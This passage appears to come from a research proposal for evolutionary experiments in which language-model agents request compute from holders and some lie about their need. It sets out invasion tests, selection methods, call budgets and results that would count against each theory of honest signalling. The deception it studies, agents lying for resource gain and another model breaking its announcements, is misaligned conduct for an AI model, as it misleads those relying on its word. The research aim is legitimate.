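| Free requests, expected penalty 0.4 | Die out (−0.053) | Spread (+0.28) |
| Free requests, no penalty | Spread (+0.228) | No difference |
| Signal cost 0.1, holders that cannot stop granting | Spread (+0.158) | Die out (−0.158) |

If holders can adapt, they refuse everyone in a population of liars. Honest askers then do better because they waste fewer requests or avoid penalties. When honest and lying askers can each invade a population of the other, as at a signal cost of 0.1, the population should end up mixed. Deception is evolutionarily stable only in the last setting, because the holders there cannot learn.

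The test should also include askers that never make a request. When holders refuse everyone, these silent askers do better than honest ones if making a request reduces the asker's payoff. Honest askers might therefore displace the liars and then be displaced by silent askers.

In a population of 20, luck can decide the outcome. Suppose agents die at random, one at a time, and a copy of another agent replaces each one. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its score. A single newcomer with no advantage would take over in 5 per cent of runs. If holders always grant requests, a single liar would take over in about 14 per cent of runs at a signal cost of 0.1 and about 3 per cent at a cost of 0.4. Telling these rates apart would require hundreds of runs.

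Stronger selection solves much of the problem. If agents leave copies in proportion to the fifth power of their scores, the two figures become about 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. As long as luck contributes little to each score, two strategies with the same average score still do equally well, so the thresholds don't change. Keeping only the few best agents is riskier because it favours strategies whose scores vary widely.

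A liar's prompt may also spread because of some other instruction in it. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founding agent, so everything in that founder's prompt could spread with it. The newcomers' prompts should therefore match the residents' except for the instruction about yellow. The unit of analysis is the population, not the individual agent, because agents with a common ancestor do not provide independent results.

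### Several starting populations

An experiment should vary the starting population, because a setting can have more than one stable outcome and a single starting population may reveal only the nearest one. At a signal cost of 0.4, honest requests are stable once established, but so is a population in which nobody asks and nobody gives. An experimenter who started only from the silent population would wrongly conclude that costs cannot keep signals honest. Starting only from an honest population would show that they can, but not whether a population is likely to become honest.

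An experiment needs at least four starting populations: nearly all honest, nearly all lying, nearly all silent, and a random mixture of rules for asking and giving. Kane and Zollman could use 1,000 starting populations for each game because they used equations instead of running agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) offers a way to do something similar with language models. It measured how well three types of agent did against one another, then used those payoffs in the replicator dynamics to see which types would survive.

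The compute game suits this method because each agent faces only two situations in a one-off meeting. Asking 40 agents to respond ten times in each situation takes 800 calls to a model. A computer can use the responses to estimate how often each agent asks or gives, then calculate every average payoff and simulate thousands of starts and invasions. Calculating the average payoffs this way also removes most of the luck from the scores.

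The shortcut covers only the strategies someone included, so finding new ones requires a model to rewrite prompts as the population evolves. If one copy in ten is rewritten, each generation adds about four new prompts, which take 80 calls to test and four to write. A run of 100 generations would take about 9,200 calls, most of which need only a one-word answer. The method fails when agents interact repeatedly, because an agent's response depends on its history, and when they write free text, because each message may be new.

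### Results that would count against each view

Each result below assumes that the scripted agents received the intended payoffs and that the experimenter has allowed for the effects of rewriting.

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Costly signals | Requests stay honest when only liars pay, and charging only honest askers does not stop lying. |
| Cost of lying | Lying declines faster when everyone pays 0.4 than when only liars do, although holders grant every request in both arms. |
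| Mixture | Average lying falls steadily as the signal cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, or does not rise with the base rate of need. |
| Rare deception | Lying remains just as profitable as it becomes common, although holders can connect one lie with the next. |
| Shared interests | Giving holders a larger share in the asker's reward increases lying. |
| Checking by receivers | A heavier penalty lowers lying permanently when holders decide whether to check, or the price of a check has no effect. |

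Some failures would be weak evidence for or against any view. If holders never become less trusting in any arm, the rewriting model may not produce suspicious prompts. The experimenter can test this by adding a few holders that always refuse. If these spread among liars, selection works and the original population lacked variety. If they don't, the payoffs or the copying procedure need checking.

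A surprising result from one model should not settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. A result found in only one model is evidence about that model's behaviour until a second model shows it too.

### Where to spend a small budget

The scripted agents and the 800-call measurement should come first, because they expose faulty payoffs cheaply and allow invasion tests from many starting points before anyone pays for a long run.

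The next experiment should compare fixed and evolving holders at a signal cost of 0.1. Several of the views depend on receivers that adapt, and the bidding and audience experiments with language models did not include such receivers. The expected difference is also large, with nearly all askers lying in one arm and 43 per cent in the other. This matters because even a large change can be statistically uncertain with ten runs per arm, as in the market experiment.

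The comparison between charging everyone and charging only liars comes next. It addresses the oldest dispute in the field, and it needs half as many calls if the holders are fixed, because only the askers have to evolve. The four combinations of signal cost and base rate need longer runs because populations have to complete their swings, but they test the mixture view's most specific prediction. Changing the holder's share in the asker's reward comes after that, since it requires only a change in the scoring and should nearly double lying.

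Testing a second model and a version with English messages would be a better use of money than testing more values of the signal cost. Language-model agents have already behaved very differently under identical payoffs, and an effect that appears only with one model and coloured labels would be a poor guide to agents that can write. Penalties and checks can come next, because holders first have to evolve a sensible rule for checking. Repeated dealings should come last, since the cheap way of measuring agents doesn't work when they have memory.
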